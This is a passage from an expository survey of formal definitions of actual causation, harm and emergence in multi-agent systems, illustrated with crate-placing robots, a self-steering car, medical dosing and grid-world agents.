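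Simultaneous actions are a further difficulty because, as Khan and colleagues point out, the definition assumes that actions happen one at a time. It therefore does not apply directly to variant B. If a logging system recorded the four simultaneous landings in some order, the trace would look like variant C, and the crate listed last would be excluded from the causes merely because of how the software breaks ties.

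### When nobody recorded the outcome

Logs often record an agent's actions but not their results. Khan and colleagues divide each action into the agent's choice and the environment's reaction, and consider what one can conclude when only the choices are recorded.

In their example, a robot sends a message and then moves through four locations in order. Entering the second or third location may make the robot vulnerable to interference, and once vulnerable it stays so. The robot is vulnerable at the end of the run. If the log shows that it became vulnerable on entering the third location, the move there is the primary cause. The move to the second location is an indirect cause, because the next move had to start from there. The message and the final move are not causes.

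If the log doesn't show where the environment produced the bad reaction, three runs fit the record. The reaction may have occurred at the second location, at the third, or at both. The robot ended up vulnerable, which rules out the run with no bad reaction. An action is *certainly* a cause if it is a cause in every run that fits the record, and *possibly* a cause if it is a cause in at least one. The move to the second location is certainly a cause, but the move to the third is only possibly one, because it added nothing if the bad reaction had already occurred at the second.

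These categories contain no probabilities, so a reaction with a one-in-a-million chance can make an action "possibly" a cause just as one with an even chance can. Khan and colleagues also do not count the environment's reaction itself as a cause, because they doubt that it makes sense to blame nature. But for someone deciding on repairs, a reaction such as a dropped signal may be the most useful cause to know about.

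The number of possible runs grows exponentially with the number of uncertain actions. With two possible reactions per action, 30 such actions give over a billion runs, and an earlier version of the method considered all of them. The 2025 version uses *regression*, the kind of rewriting that turned "one more crate will break the platform" into "the load is over 60 kg". It rewrites a question about the state after the last action as an equivalent question about the state before it, and repeats this back to the start, so it doesn't need to list the runs. Khan and colleagues prove that the rewritten question has the same answer as the original, but their theorem doesn't limit how long the rewritten question may become.

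### Six kinds of surplus cause

Sarmiento, Bourgne and Ganascia (2025), in *Formalising Overdetermination in a Labelled Transition System*, offer another response to the complaint about textbook examples. They classify the troublesome cases so that one can prove how a definition applies to a whole class of them. Their framework, a *labelled transition system*, consists of states joined by arrows, and each arrow carries the set of events that take the system from one state to the next. A set can hold several events, so the framework can represent simultaneous crates. A policy gives the events that occur in each state at each time, including states that the actual run never reached.

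Testing whether two events overdetermine an effect requires computing four runs: the actual one, one without the first event, one without the second, and one without either. The events overdetermine the effect if it occurs in the first three runs but not in the last. In variant B, every pair of crates meets this condition.

Sarmiento and colleagues then compare the two chains of events that lead towards the effect. They consider all 13 ways two intervals of time can relate to each other and identify six kinds of case.

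| Case | What happens to the second chain | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Early preemption | The first chain cuts it off | One assassin poisons a traveller's canteen and another empties it |
| Late preemption | The effect cuts it off | One forest fire burns down a house just before another arrives |
| Synchronous duplicative | It finishes at the same time, through a different condition | Two parallel switches in a circuit close together |
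| Asynchronous duplicative | It finishes later, through a different condition | The two switches close one after the other |
| Symmetric | It finishes at the same time, through the same condition | Two assassins each pour a lethal dose into one drink |
| Trumping | It finishes later and makes true what was already true | A second bridge falls into a river that a first has already blocked |

Applying the classification shows that a version of the NESS test written for actions and states counts only the preempting event as a cause in preemption cases, but counts both events in duplicative and symmetric cases.

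A small change in how the model describes an event can change how an example is classified. If a boat stops because an obstacle is in front of it, the two bridges are a case of late preemption, since the boat never reaches the second one. If it stops because the river is blocked, the same bridges are a case of trumping. If the model records each blockage separately, they are duplicative. Batusov and Soutchanski had hoped that describing a domain faithfully would reduce disagreements between definitions. It may, but all three descriptions here are faithful, so a modeller who no longer chooses variables still has to choose how to write the conditions for an event.

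Timing raises a similar problem. The test checks for the effect at the same time step in each run. Variant C has the structure of late preemption, but without the third crate the platform would fall one turn later, so the test, read literally, excludes it. To include it, the modeller would have to treat the two falls as simultaneous, which reopens the dispute over whether a slightly later collapse is a different collapse.

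Testing one pair of events takes only four runs, but testing every pair in a trace of 1,000 events can take around half a million runs. The method also works only for events that one can remove without replacing them, so it does not apply to a car that must turn left if it does not turn right.

### Causing and being able to prevent

One tradition in multi-agent systems research holds a group of agents responsible for an outcome if the group caused it, and another if the group had a strategy that would have prevented it. *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems* (Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani, 2025) connects the two by converting a causal model into a *concurrent game structure*, a set of states in which each agent chooses a move and the moves together determine the next state. Each possible value of an agent's variable becomes a move, and making that move corresponds to an intervention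 in the causal model. Agents whose variables depend on those of other agents move after them.

In one example, a car has a distracted driver and an obstacle ahead. A detector signals the obstacle, a driving assistant brakes, and there is no collision. The driver and the detector move first and the assistant second, which gives 13 states, eight of them final. If the detector had not signalled, the assistant would not have braked and the car would have crashed. The signal is therefore a but-for cause of the safe outcome, and so is the braking. In the game structure, the detector and the assistant each had a strategy that would have led to a crash. *Causality in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kerkhove, 2025) summarises the general result that a group is a but-for cause of an outcome exactly when it had a strategy to prevent that outcome. The correspondence is more complicated for the Halpern-Pearl definition.

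The result assumes that all the other agents behave as the causal model prescribes. In variant C, the third robot could not have saved the platform by holding back alone, but the third and fourth could have saved it by both holding back. The fourth robot still did not contribute to the collapse, because the platform was already wreckage when its crate landed. A robot can therefore be part of a group that could have prevented the collapse without having contributed to it.

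The structure has one final state for each combination of moves, so 30 agents with two moves each would need over a billion final states. It also requires a causal model without loops, a restriction Kerkhove hopes to relax by adding time to the model. Karimian, Khan and Lespérance use the situation calculus to study such structures in *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures*.

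An intervention on a move changes a single action by an agent. Chakraborty, Caulfield and Pym (2025), in *Causality and Decision-making*, instead use interventions that replace a component's whole rule of behaviour, after which the system continues under the new rule. This suits questions about repair, because an engineer who fixes a robot normally changes the rule it follows.

### Agents that see only part of the state

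In most real systems, no agent sees the whole state. The standard model for this is the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process*. At each step, every agent receives its own partial observation and chooses an action, and the combined actions produce the next state, with some randomness. An agent's *information state* is the input to its policy, such as a summary of its observations and actions so far.

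*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) finds that existing definitions of cause give odd answers in systems that move from state to state. In its first example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water, and the assassin's policy is to poison it unless it is already poisoned. The assassin poisons the water at the first chance, leaves it alone at the second, and the victim dies. Changing only the first action would not save the victim, because the assassin would then poison the water at the second chance. The second action must also be held at "do not poison". The but-for cause is therefore poisoning the water and later *not* poisoning it, so the assassin's restraint counts as part of the cause of death.

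In the second example, a bodyguard can put an antidote in either the water or the wine. The assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard puts the antidote in the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The Halpern-Pearl definition counts the bodyguard's choice as a cause because, with the poison held fixed in the wine, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the poison was in the wine only because the antidote was in the water, and the bodyguard could not have saved the victim. Ranking worlds by normality does not help, because if a world with both substances in one drink is less normal than the actual one, no action counts as a cause.

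The definition that Triantafyllou and colleagues propose starts from a but-for cause and divides its actions into two groups. Let A be one or more actions with actual values a, and W any further actions with actual values w. Then A = a is an actual cause of φ, under the *contingency* W = w′, if three conditions hold:

1. A = a and W = w together form a but-for cause of φ. Changing them to a′ and w′ prevents the outcome, and no smaller selection of these actions would do.
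2. For every action in A, the agent's information state is the same in the changed run as it was in the actual run.
3. For every action in W, the agent's information state is different in the changed run.

The division is needed because an action is a response to what the agent knew. At the second chance, the assassin left alone water that was already poisoned. In the run where the water is still clean, the assassin faces a choice that never came up, and we cannot infer from the recorded restraint how that choice would go. The later action therefore belongs to the contingency, and only the first poisoning is a cause. In the second example, changing the assassin's action is enough by itself, so the first condition excludes any larger set that includes the bodyguard's action.

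The definition does less well on variant C. The fourth robot's policy is to place its crate when its turn comes, so its information state is only that its turn has come, whether or not the platform is standing. Changing the third robot's action prevents the collapse only if the fourth's changes too. Both robots act on the same information in the two runs, so their actions jointly count as a cause, although the fourth crate did not contribute to the collapse. If the fourth robot's policy had taken the platform's condition into account, even while leading to the same placement, its action would have been a contingency and not part of the cause. Because the definition concerns decisions, the backward search is the better choice for finding which crates broke the platform.

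Triantafyllou and colleagues also measured how often the definitions diverge in simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game in which players bid at the same time. In most of the 12-action games, the Halpern-Pearl definition included among the causes at least two actions that failed the same-information condition, and the but-for definition included at least three. Triantafyllou and colleagues proposed that condition themselves, so these counts cannot show which definition is right, but they do show that the definitions also disagree outside the assassin examples.

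### What each definition needs

| Definition | Record of the run | Further knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement causes | every action in strict order, with its outcome | when each action is possible and what it changes |
| Possible and certain causes | every action in strict order, without outcomes | the same, plus the reactions each action can meet |
| Overdetermination in a transition system | the events at each time step | the transitions, and a policy that also covers states the run never reached |
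| Causal concurrent game structures | the values of everything the model takes as given from outside | a full causal model without loops, divided into agents and environment |
| Actual causes under partial observation | every state, observation and action | a full causal model, including each agent's policy and the chance events of the run |

The backward search needs the least information, because a good log contains the trace and the designers usually know what each action does. Policies are harder to obtain. To find out what an agent built on a language model would have done in a state it never reached, an investigator has to run it in that state.

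Even complete policies can leave the answer open when chance is involved. Triantafyllou and colleagues point out that several causal models can fit the same probabilities but imply different outcomes for what would have happened in a particular run. For example, a robot might place its crate on a platform half the time, whether a warning light is on or off. It might be tossing a coin and ignoring the light. Or it might place the crate on heads only if the light is on, and on tails only if the light is off. Tests that use one setting of the light at a time can't distinguish these two models. But if the light was off and the robot placed the crate, turning the light on would have made no difference under the first model, while under the second the robot would not have placed the crate.

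## From causing a state change to causing a harm

The collapse of a platform is the same state change whether the platform lands on an empty floor or on a worker's foot. The owner may even welcome it if he was going to demolish the platform anyway. Calling the collapse a harm adds the claim that it left someone worse off, which requires a baseline for comparison.

On the *counterfactual comparative account*, an event harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) describe this as the most widely accepted definition. The philosopher Ben Bradley, whom Beckers and colleagues quote, thought in 2012 that it faced fatal counterexamples and that no rival had caught on. He called harm a "Frankensteinian jumble" and wanted philosophers to replace it with better-behaved notions. He considered two problems very serious: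 preemption, and the difference between harming someone and merely failing to benefit them.

### Harm that was coming anyway

Suppose a worker is standing under the platform in variant C. Without the third crate, the fourth would have brought the platform down on him a moment later. He would have been no better off, so on the comparative account the third crate did not harm him.

Beckers and colleagues give the example of a drone that misidentifies a refugee camp as a rebel camp and bombs it. The real rebels, camped nearby, were about to attack and kill all the refugees. The refugees would have died either way, yet the bombing surely harmed them.

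Preemption defeats the comparative account for the same reason it defeats the but-for test, and Beckers and colleagues deal with it the same way. They replace "would have been better off without it" with the modified Halpern-Pearl definition of an actual cause, which allows some facts to be held fixed in the comparison. If we hold fixed that the rebels' attack killed nobody, the refugees would survive without the bombing.

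### Golf clubs and tips

A better definition of cause does not solve the other problem, which is that an action can cause someone to be worse off than they would have been without harming them. Suppose Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. If he had not kept them, he would have given them to Robin, who would have been better off. Keeping the clubs is clearly a but-for cause of Robin's not having them, but it would be strange to say that Batman harmed him.

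Beckers and colleagues argue that this seems strange because Robin had no claim to the clubs. They add a *default utility* to the model, a level of well-being to compare with the actual outcome. If the default is that Robin has no clubs, he is no worse off than the default, so there is no harm. If Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received a new set every season, the default plausibly includes the clubs, and Batman harms him by keeping them.

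Similarly, a customer who doesn't tip leaves the waiter worse off than if he had been tipped. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips and nearly always get them, many people would call this a harm. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, they would not. The causal equations and the utilities can be identical in the two cases, so only the default can distinguish them.

### The three conditions

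In the definition that Beckers and colleagues arrive at, O is the outcome for the person, u(O) its utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and d the default utility. Suppose that X = x actually happened and the outcome was o. Then X = x *harms* the person if there is an alternative x′ such that:

- H1. u(o) < d. The person ends up below the default.
- H2. For some better outcome o′, X = x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

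It *strictly harms* the person if the same alternative also meets a further condition:

- H3. u(o) ≤ u(o″), where o″ is the outcome that x′ would really have led to.

The outcomes o′ and o″ are usually the same. They differ when o′ comes from an imagined run with some facts held fixed, while o″ is what would have followed with nothing held fixed. H3 therefore excludes cases where the alternative would have turned out worse.

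H1 alone would be too weak a test, because it would count some successful operations as harms. When surgery can give only temporary relief from a disease, it leaves the patient short of full health, the natural default. But the alternative was death, so H2 fails and the surgeon did no harm. H2 alone would again make Batman's decision a harm.

The definition still gives an awkward result when there are surplus causes. If the worker stands under the platform in variant B, no single placement meets H2, but any two together do. Six pairs of placements therefore count as harmful, but no robot counts as having harmed him by itself.

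### Bob and the manufacturer

Bob's car steered into a safety fence because a stationary vehicle was eight seconds ahead and the standard warning allows the driver ten. Beckers and colleagues give Bob a utility of 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence, and 0 if he hits the vehicle. They suppose that the manufacturer programmed two options for such situations, steering into the fence (F = 1) and doing nothing (F = 0). With C for the presence of the vehicle, FH for hitting the fence and CH for hitting the vehicle, the equations are:

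F = C

FH = F

CH = 1 if C = 1 and FH = 0, otherwise 0

O = 0.5 if FH = 1; 0 if FH = 0 and CH = 1; 1 if both are 0

In the actual run, the car hits the fence, CH is 0 and O is 0.5. We take being unhurt as the default, so d is 1, and H1 holds because 0.5 is less than 1. To test H2, we set F to 0 and hold CH at its actual value of 0. The car then hits nothing and O is 1, so steering into the fence rather than doing nothing caused an injury rather than no injury. H2 therefore also holds, and the car harmed Bob.

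Testing H3 means setting F to 0 and holding nothing fixed. The car then hits the vehicle and O is 0. Since 0.5 is more than 0, H3 fails and the harm is not strict. The manufacturer can admit that its car harmed Bob and still maintain that it was right to do so, because doing nothing would have been a strict harm.

Even the weaker verdict is disputed. H2 relies on a peculiar imagined run in which the car drives straight at a stationary vehicle without hitting it. The philosophers Carlson, Johansson and Risberg considered a case with essentially the same structure and denied that there was any harm. Beckers and colleagues disagree.

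Bob instead complains that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. This adds a third option to the model, F = 2. If he is right about his driving, alerting him leads to an outcome of 1, so all three conditions hold and the car strictly harmed him.

Beckers and colleagues do not take sides, since they aim to identify exactly what the disagreement is about. Part of it is factual, and one can test in a simulator whether a driver like Bob can take over and steer clear in under eight seconds. The rest is about whether alerting him counts as an option at all, given that the software did not allow it. It seems wrong to count only the options the manufacturer programmed, because a company could then avoid findings of strict harm by giving its cars fewer options.

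The same question comes up for human rescuers. Veronica breaks Betty's arm while pulling her out of a fast river by that arm. If the model contains only "pull" and "don't pull", the rescue did no harm. If Veronica could have pulled without breaking the arm, whether the break counts as harm depends on the default. Beckers and colleagues find it defensible to set the default for a drowning woman so low that the broken arm still does not count as harm.

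### Measuring harm against a default action

Richens and colleagues put the default in a different place. They compare what the agent did with a *default action*, such as giving a placebo or following the usual clinical policy. Let a be the action taken, x the context, y the outcome, ā the default action and U the utility of the person affected. With a finite list of possible outcomes, the harm is

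h(a, x, y) = Σ P(Y_ā = y* | a, x, y) · max{0, U(ā, x, y*) − U(a, x, y)}

where the sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have had. For each y*, one works out how much better off the person would have been, counting zero if she would not have been better off. One then weights this by the probability of y*, given what actually happened to her. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit. Averaged over outcomes, benefit minus harm equals the gain in expected utility over the default action.

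The formula can distinguish between treatments that have the same recovery rate. In one example, half the people with a disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both therefore have a recovery rate of 80%. A system that compares only recovery rates cannot choose between them, although Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1. With "no treatment" as the default action, treatment 1 has an expected harm of 0, because everyone who dies after it would have died without it. Treatment 2 has an expected harm of 0.1.

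Richens and colleagues get 0.1 by assuming that treatment 2 kills 20% of patients whether or not they would have survived untreated. Half of all patients would have survived untreated, so the harm is 0.5 × 0.2. If the treatment killed only patients who would have died anyway, the harm would be 0. If it killed only those who would have lived, the harm would be 0.2. A trial could not reveal which case holds, because all three give the same recovery rates and nobody can observe one patient both with and without the drug.

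### Lower doses of aripiprazole

To build an agent that avoids harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from utility:

V = U − λh

The number λ sets how strongly the agent avoids harm. At λ = 0, whether the agent caused a bad outcome makes no difference to its choice. The test case was choosing a dose of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug. It used a statistical model, fitted to the pooled results of earlier randomised trials, that predicts how far a patient's symptoms improve at each daily dose. The model lets patients differ in how they respond to the drug. Utility was the improvement in symptoms, and the default action was a dose of zero.

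The best dose was 19.3 mg a day with λ at 0 and 17.3 mg with λ at 100. Near the top of the curve, small gains in average improvement came with large increases in harm, so a dose below the usual optimum could halve the expected harm while giving up 0.2% of the treatment effect, or cut it by 90% while giving up only 2%.

These figures describe a model, and "harm" in them means only that a patient's symptoms would have improved more with no drug. It excludes side effects. The result also depends on how the model links a patient's response at one dose to the same patient's response at zero, which could not be observed in the trials. Still, the experiment shows that maximising the average benefit can allow harm that could be avoided with very little loss of benefit.

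### Two thieves, and two kinds of comparison

The formula by itself uses but-for comparisons, so it works poorly for cases of preemption. Richens and colleagues address this by distinguishing *total harm* from *direct harm*. Total harm includes everything that would have followed from the default action. Direct harm excludes chosen causal paths, typically those that run through someone else's actions.

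Richens and colleagues defend the distinction between direct and total harm with two cases that have the same equations. In one, a thief steals one of a man's two dollars, which stops a second thief from stealing both. In the other, a torturer is about to kill a captive slowly, and a distant onlooker who can't stop her shoots the captive dead to spare him. People tend to say that the first thief harmed her victim and that the onlooker did not harm the captive. Richens and colleagues think people are judging the direct harm in the theft and the total harm in the shooting. Under the definition with H1 to H3, both acts are harms and neither is a strict harm, so it does not separate the cases.

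Applied to Bob's car, the two approaches give these results:

| Alternative to the fence | Bob's utility | H1 to H3 | Total harm | Direct harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | harm, not strict | 0 | 0.5 |
| Alert Bob, who steers clear | 1 | strict harm | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Alert Bob, who reacts too late | 0 | harm, not strict | 0 | 0.5 |

The direct harm in each row leaves out the crash that the swerve prevented. Beckers and colleagues object that letting modellers choose which paths to count gives them an extra way to tailor the result. Richens and colleagues reply that statisticians have long chosen both a baseline and a set of paths when measuring a treatment's effect, and that nobody expects the definition of an effect to specify them.

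### The doctor who followed the guidelines

The sharpest disagreement is over the default action. In 2022 Beckers and colleagues described a doctor who prescribes a medicine to which the patient has a very rare allergic reaction, far worse than the original complaint. They argued that the doctor plainly harmed the patient. But if the default action is to follow clinical guidelines, and the doctor did so, the formula compares the action with itself and the harm is zero. Using a default utility avoids this result, because the patient ends up well below normal health whatever the guidelines recommend.

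Richens and colleagues answer that "default" means only a baseline for comparison, like a placebo in a trial. Any action compared with itself shows no harm, but this is trivial and doesn't make the action harmless. The baseline is no treatment when the question is whether the medicine harmed the patient, and the standard treatment when the complaint is that a doctor withheld it. They also deny that their formula treats every morally preferable action as harmless. If treatment 1 were unavailable, treatment 2 might be the right choice because it saves more people than doing nothing, but its expected harm would still be 0.1.

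In the 2024 version of their paper, Beckers and colleagues no longer speak of the morally preferable action. They object instead that the notion of a default action has little purpose if any action can serve as the default, and that if only some can, Richens and colleagues have not said how to tell which. The formula determines whether an action caused harm only relative to a baseline that someone has to supply. Richens and colleagues accept this. They think the question of whether an action caused harm has no answer without a baseline, and that the context usually makes clear which one the speaker means.

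### The officer on the riverbank

Richens and colleagues accept that an action harms someone only if it actually caused something bad for that person, but deny that this is enough. In their example, a soldier is drowning and his officer could swim out to him. Two enemy sharpshooters are watching. One will shoot the soldier if the officer attempts a rescue, and the other will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays on the bank, and the soldier is shot dead.

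If we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, and suppose that the officer had attempted a rescue, then neither sharpshooter fires and the soldier lives. The officer's staying put is therefore an actual cause of the death, and with being alive as the default, it is also a harm. Yet the soldier would have died whatever the officer did. H3 does not rule out the harm, because it allows ties and the soldier dies either way, so the officer counts as having *strictly* harmed him.

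Beckers and colleagues regard this as a variant of their own puzzle about an officer and a spy, and therefore as an unsolved problem about causation in general. They may be right, but a definition of harm based on actual causation still gives the wrong answer too.

Beckers and colleagues do defend their verdict in another disputed case. Batman again keeps his golf clubs, but now, without his knowledge, a robber is planning to attack Robin and would not dare if Robin were holding a club. Robin is robbed. If the default is "no clubs and no robbery", Batman's decision harmed Robin. Richens and colleagues see only another failure to benefit, since Batman owed Robin nothing. Beckers and colleagues reply that causing a robbery is different from causing someone not to receive a gift. They use "harm" in a morally neutral sense, as when a forest fire harms people, so their verdict does not imply that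 Batman is to blame.

This neutral sense suits an investigator who wants to settle what happened before asking who was at fault. But it is not entirely neutral, because Beckers and colleagues choose the default for the golf clubs by asking what Robin is entitled to expect, which is a question about norms.

The two sides also disagree about whether a theft is harmful if someone else replaces the money. A thief takes money through a man's credit card, and a colleague gives him the same amount. He ends up at the default, so H1 fails and by that condition there is no harm. Richens and colleagues insist that the theft was still harmful, which Beckers and colleagues take as a sign that their opponents are really talking about blame. It may be more useful to ask when the outcome should be measured. The man was short of money until the gift arrived, so a model whose outcome is his balance before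 then would show a harm under H1 too.

Another objection is that H2 is satisfied if *any* available alternative would have been better. Some patients die after treatment 1 who would have survived treatment 2, so treatment 1 counts as harming them, although nobody is ever worse off with it than with no treatment. Richens and colleagues point out that doctors would call treatment 1 less effective for those patients, not harmful. The problem is worse for a system choosing among thousands of actions, because it will almost always have passed over one that would have turned out better for somebody. H2 then excludes very little, and whether an action counts as harmful depends almost entirely on the choice of default.

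### Harm as a design requirement

We can use the definitions to specify how a system should behave, as well as to judge it afterwards. Training a system to avoid harm by penalising bad outcomes, without a causal model, can go wrong, as an example from Richens and colleagues shows. Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a lot of uncertainty. Her software assistant could multiply her stake by up to 20, cancel the investment and return her $80, or make a trade that adds $10 to her return for certain. An assistant that penalises variation in the return never makes the trade, because the trade does not reduce that variation. If its aversion to risk is strong enough, it cancels the investment. An assistant that penalises harm, measured against leaving the investment alone, makes the trade once the penalty weight λ is high enough, because the trade cannot leave Alice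 worse off.

They also prove that for any objective that depends only on the context, the action and its outcome, some change in the environment will make that objective favour a needlessly harmful action. An action is needlessly harmful if another would serve the person at least as well and do less expected harm. The proof assumes that the person's preferences depend to some degree on outcomes and that there are at least two actions besides the default. Retraining the system in the new environment with the same objective does not help. The theorem does not establish how likely such a change is, and it relies on their own definition of harm.

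Checking a system from outside is harder than writing the penalty. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask what an observer can infer from an AI system's behaviour about how much harm the system expects a decision to cause compared with a baseline decision. They assume that the system acts as if guided by an internal causal model that correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the environment where the observer watches it. Even then, the observer can only narrow the expected harm to a range. They find that the range for a comparable measure of fairness is always too wide for an observer to conclude that the system is even close to fair.

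The range for harm can also be too wide to be useful. For treatment 2, the recovery rates are consistent with any expected harm between 0 and 0.2. If a specification set a limit of 0.05, an observer who knew only those rates could not tell whether a system that prescribes treatment 2 had exceeded it.

### Compared with what?

Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital where software reads brain scans and recommends surgery. The software is more accurate overall than human doctors, but it misses one patient's operable tumour and she dies. Her family compares her death with what would probably have happened had a human read the scan. The hospital replies that using the software is the best policy, so the only fair comparison is with outcomes that were possible under that policy. The family and the hospital could agree on every causal fact and still disagree about whether the software harmed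 her.

Both groups of researchers regard this dependence on a comparison as a strength. They have a good case, since other ordinary judgments also depend on one. Richens and colleagues note that one can't say whether a treatment is effective without saying what it is compared with. If a harm finding states the default and the alternatives considered, readers who prefer another comparison can reach their own verdict.

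This dependence on the default becomes a defect when an interested party chooses the default after the event. Beckers and colleagues offer no rule for choosing one and knew of no discussion of how to do so. The manufacturer of Bob's car could have declared before the crash that it would judge a swerve against promptly alerting the driver, or against doing nothing. Either declaration would have settled much of the argument in advance.

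Some verdicts are less sensitive to the choice of default. The worker under the platform in variant C was healthy before it fell, and he would stay healthy under any plausible default. Leaving a crate off the platform is also an obvious alternative to placing it there. The third crate therefore harmed him on any reasonable choice of default utility, provided the definition of cause can handle the fourth crate.

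## What makes behaviour emergent

In variant D, all three crates end up on one platform because each robot after the first copies the one before it. Many people would call that pile-up emergent, but people use the word in at least five senses.

| Sense | Behaviour is emergent if | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | the whole can show it and no single part can | water is fluid, but a molecule of water is not |
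| Weak | one can derive it from the parts and their rules, but only by simulation | the final size of some patterns in the Game of Life, described below |
| Strong | nobody could derive it from the parts, even in principle | consciousness, according to some philosophers |
| Surprising | an observer did not expect it | a pile-up that the robots' designer failed to foresee |
| Learned | a single model acquired it in training without anyone planning it | an unplanned skill of a language model |

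The philosopher Bedau, in *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence*, distinguishes nominal, weak and strong emergence. Writers often conflate them. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence and Causality in Complex Systems*, list the new abilities of large language models alongside flocking birds.

Surprise has no bearing on what caused a harm. The pile-up of crates has the same causes even if it surprises one engineer and not another. Surprise may matter for blame, which depends partly on what someone could have foreseen.

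Learned behaviour in a single model is also a separate matter. Even if nobody planned the behaviour, the trace shows the action and which agent took it, but not how training produced that policy. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a group version, *emergent agency*, in which new goals or capabilities arise when people combine systems that are innocuous separately. They warned that developers were testing AI systems in isolation, which could miss an ability that no single system has.

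Strong emergence would change the search for causes, because the whole would have causal powers that did not come from its parts. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, finds this "uncomfortably like magic" and notes that its defenders kept citing the same papers by Roger Sperry and Michael Polanyi, most of them about 25 years old by then. An investigator has little reason to expect strong emergence in software, because each state of a program follows from the previous state, the code and the inputs, including any random numbers.

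Nominal emergence is too broad to be much help. Even a circle has it, since no single point is round. But anyone who knows that the points are all the same distance from a centre can work out the shape. Philosophers call properties that follow this easily from the parts *resultant*. For attribution, it matters more whether the parts just add up or affect each other, and how hard the result is to work out.

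### Adding weights and copying choices

In variant A, each crate contributes 40 kg whatever the other robots do, so the load on the platform is the sum of the crates' separate weights. This is accumulation. Fromm, in *Types and Forms of Emergence*, does not count such totals and averages as emergent, because the parts have the same property as the whole. An average salary is not emergent, since each person has a salary, but the pressure of a gas marginally qualifies, since a single particle has no pressure.

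The platform's collapse under accumulated weight is abrupt but not emergent. Predicting it only requires adding up the weights and comparing the total with the platform's 100 kg limit.

In variant D, adding up what each robot would do alone gives the wrong probability of a pile-up. Suppose a robot with no other robot to copy picks one of the two platforms at random. If three robots chose separately, two of the eight equally likely combinations would put every crate on the same platform. The pile-up would therefore happen a quarter of the time, whereas with copying it happens every time.

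Fromm classes imitation as positive feedback, in which a change leads to more of the same change. When shoppers take an item's popularity as a sign of its value, they buy it and make it more popular, which is how fads and market bubbles grow. Small accidents at the start can then determine the outcome. If the first robot had picked the other platform, all three crates would have gone there.

Variant D also involves some accumulation. Copying puts all the crates in one place, and their combined weight then makes the platform under them fall.

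### Behaviour one has to simulate

Bedau defines weak emergence for a system whose small parts change according to a rule. A large-scale state of the system is *weakly emergent* if one can derive it from the rule and the external conditions, but only by simulation. The external conditions are the starting state and anything that later enters from outside or happens by chance. Simulating means applying the rule to every part, step by step, until the large-scale state appears or fails to appear.

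His main example is the Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised. It runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours were alive at the previous step. A living cell survives if two or three were, and otherwise dies. One pattern of five living cells, the R pentomino, grows in all directions and throws off smaller patterns that glide away. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it grows for ever is to run it, which shows that it settles down after 1,103 steps.

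Bedau contrasts this with a rule he calls Spreading Life, under which a cell comes alive if any neighbour was alive and then never dies. A single living cell becomes a steadily growing square. Since one can calculate the square's size at any future step without working through the earlier ones, nothing in Spreading Life is weakly emergent.

By this standard, variant D is not weakly emergent either. Its pile-up arises from interaction between the robots, but the copying rule has a similar shortcut, simple enough to work out in one's head. Every crate goes wherever the first one went, however many robots there are. If each robot instead joined a platform that two or three of its neighbours were using and avoided more crowded ones, someone would probably have to run the system to learn where the crates end up. Bedau accepts that weak emergence comes in degrees.

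For Bedau, behaviour is weakly emergent if there is no shortcut for predicting it, whether or not anyone knows that. Even a calculator vastly faster than any human would have to go through the steps. If someone later finds a shortcut, the behaviour was never weakly emergent. Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, also requires the large-scale states to be compressible, meaning that some description of them is shorter than a full list of what every part is doing.

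Weakly emergent behaviour has ordinary causes. Bedau holds that a large-scale pattern has effects only through its parts. The R pentomino stops growing because particular cells had particular neighbours at particular steps, and one could delete any starting cell and rerun the game to see what difference it made. The definitions of cause in the earlier sections therefore still apply. However, the result has no short explanation, so it is hard to pick out the steps that matter.

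### A definition for groups of agents

Altmann, Schönberger and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in Multi-Agent Systems*, define emergence by comparing a group with its members. Each agent i has a policy πᵢ. Combining the policies gives the joint policy of the whole system:

π = π₁ ⊗ … ⊗ π_N

A specification F is a test that comes out true if the behaviour is acceptable and false if it isn't. The system has an emergent property if

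F(π) ≠ F(π₁) ∧ … ∧ F(π_N)

where ∧ means "and". In words, testing the group gives a different answer from testing every member separately.

In Altmann and colleagues' account, the designer has an intended specification F* for the whole system, such as "collect all the coins in as few steps as possible". An agent that sees only its own surroundings can't follow F* directly, so the designer gives each agent a local specification that approximates its share of the task. Training then produces a policy that approximately meets this local specification. Even if training worked perfectly, meeting all the local specifications might not be enough to meet F*. Altmann and colleagues call the behaviour emergent when the system meets all the local specifications but violates F*.

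They built two small grid worlds to show this. In one, two agents collect coins, each heading for the nearest. If both set off towards the same coin, the agent further away arrives too late, turns to the next coin and is late again, so it follows the other around without collecting anything. In the other world, two agents have to swap rooms through a single door. They start at equal distances from it, arrive together and block each other until the run ends after 30 steps.

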